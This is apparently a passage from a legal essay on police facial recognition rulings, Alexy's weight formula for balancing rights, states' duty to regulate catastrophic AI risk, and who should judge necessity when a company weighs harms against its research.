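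In the latest English ruling, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis* (April 2026), the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. Officers in London had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after their cameras matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He challenged the policy with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The policy allowed live face recognition in only three kinds of situation, such as at crime hotspots or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be present. It also set criteria for whom police could look for and required senior officers to approve each use.

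Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether its benefits justified mistakes like the one that affected Thompson. Page (2026) says in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that their narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. According to Big Brother Watch, the police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year and paid Thompson a settlement, and he is seeking to appeal.

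Austria's data protection authority ruled against the police for comparing a climate protester's photograph with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The police had opened a criminal investigation, which they later dropped. They relied on a law originally written for fingerprint records. According to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, the group that brought the complaint, the authority decided that this law was not a sufficient basis and that the safeguards had to be in the law itself, not just in the police force's internal rules.

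Three of these four decisions depended wholly or partly on whether clear rules governed the police. A company that writes its own conditions of sale, and can change them when revenue falls, would have trouble meeting that requirement. None of the decisions addressed what the vendor owed the people its software picked out.

### Alexy's weight formula

Courts rarely explain exactly how they strike a fair balance. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has proposed a formula for it. For each side of a dispute, we multiply three numbers:

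- the abstract weight of the right or interest, meaning its importance apart from the case at hand
- how seriously the decision would affect it
- how reliable the evidence for that effect is

Alexy's basic scale gives the first two a value of 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The side with the larger product wins.

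Suppose a law lets developers copy private messages without asking, to train a system that detects dangerous requests. Preventing a catastrophe has the highest abstract weight, and losing the system would be serious, but the evidence that it would prevent a catastrophe is poor, so the safety side scores 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. Privacy has a moderate abstract weight, but the intrusion is serious and nobody doubts that it would happen. Privacy therefore scores 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 and outweighs safety here. If better evidence raised the reliability on the safety side to 1/2, the two sides would tie at 8, and Alexy holds that the legislature may then choose.

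The table adds a wrongful jailing, with the highest value for each factor.

| Interest | Abstract weight | Seriousness | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe, poor evidence | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Preventing catastrophe, plausible evidence | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Privacy of messages | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Preventing catastrophe, certain evidence | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Not going to jail for someone else's crime | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

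Nothing can score more than 4 for seriousness on this scale, so a measure certain to prevent human extinction would only tie with the certain wrongful jailing of one person. Alexy also offers a finer scale from 1 to 256, but extinction is surely more than 256 times as bad as a trivial intrusion. In another respect, the formula is too generous to the company. If we count its one-in-a-million chance of success as a matter of reliability, that chance still scores 1/4, the lowest score available.

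The numbers therefore do little to help compare a tiny chance of extinction with a common injustice, but the formula's treatment of evidence is more useful. In the example about private messages, the stakes already have the highest score, so a developer cannot win by claiming that more future lives are at stake and has to produce better evidence that its system works.

### States' duty to prevent a catastrophe

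Rights can also favor reducing the risk of catastrophe, because people have a right to life and governments have some duty to protect it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this duty requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action to prevent possible serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law, although they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. They think existing rules address separate problems, such as privacy and consumer safety, but not the risk of extinction.

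European case law gives this argument some support. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. States can therefore have duties to address dangers that develop slowly and threaten almost everyone. But the court could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that Switzerland had already missed. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned protection from a violent criminal, the court required a "real and immediate" risk to life that the authorities knew or should have known about. A government could argue that the risk of an AI catastrophe does not yet meet that standard.

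Druzin and colleagues also say experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is greater than zero. That alone cannot create a duty to regulate, since almost any technology carries some risk. Their argument is stronger where it relies on the many experts who consider the risk far from trivial.

If they are right, a court would have to weigh the rights of people whom AI harms now against the right to life of everyone whom a catastrophe would kill, not just against a company's hopes for the future. But the duty belongs to states, and a state can fulfil it most directly by restricting dangerous developers. The duty does not permit a developer to infringe rights on the state's behalf. The German court made a related point about the hijacked plane when it said that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that respect the passengers' rights.

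### Who gets to decide

Neither necessity nor proportionality fits a company very well. The necessity defence excuses people who had to act quickly in an emergency, but the face-search company wants to do the same thing every year for twenty years. Proportionality binds governments, which is why Bridges, Glukhin and Thompson all brought their cases against the state. Some laws make companies do similar balancing, as the GDPR does when a developer claims a legitimate interest, but a regulator or court can overrule the company's conclusion.

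A company that weighed the jailings against its research would be judging its own case. Lord Coleridge asked who should judge necessity, and that question is at least as serious for such a company as it was for Dudley, who had no court to consult.

People with more time have sometimes gone to court first. In 2000, doctors in Manchester wanted to separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's. The operation would certainly kill Mary, but without it both girls would probably die within months. The parents refused permission, so the hospital asked a court. Each twin had her own lawyers, and the Court of Appeal allowed the operation, which Jodie survived. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. He required that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that the doctors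 do no more than was reasonably necessary, and that the harm they caused not be out of proportion to the harm they avoided.

The face-search company's evidence is far weaker than the doctors' and would probably fail the first of these requirements. The company could still submit its estimate to a court or regulator before signing another contract, with a lawyer representing the people its software is likely to pick out.
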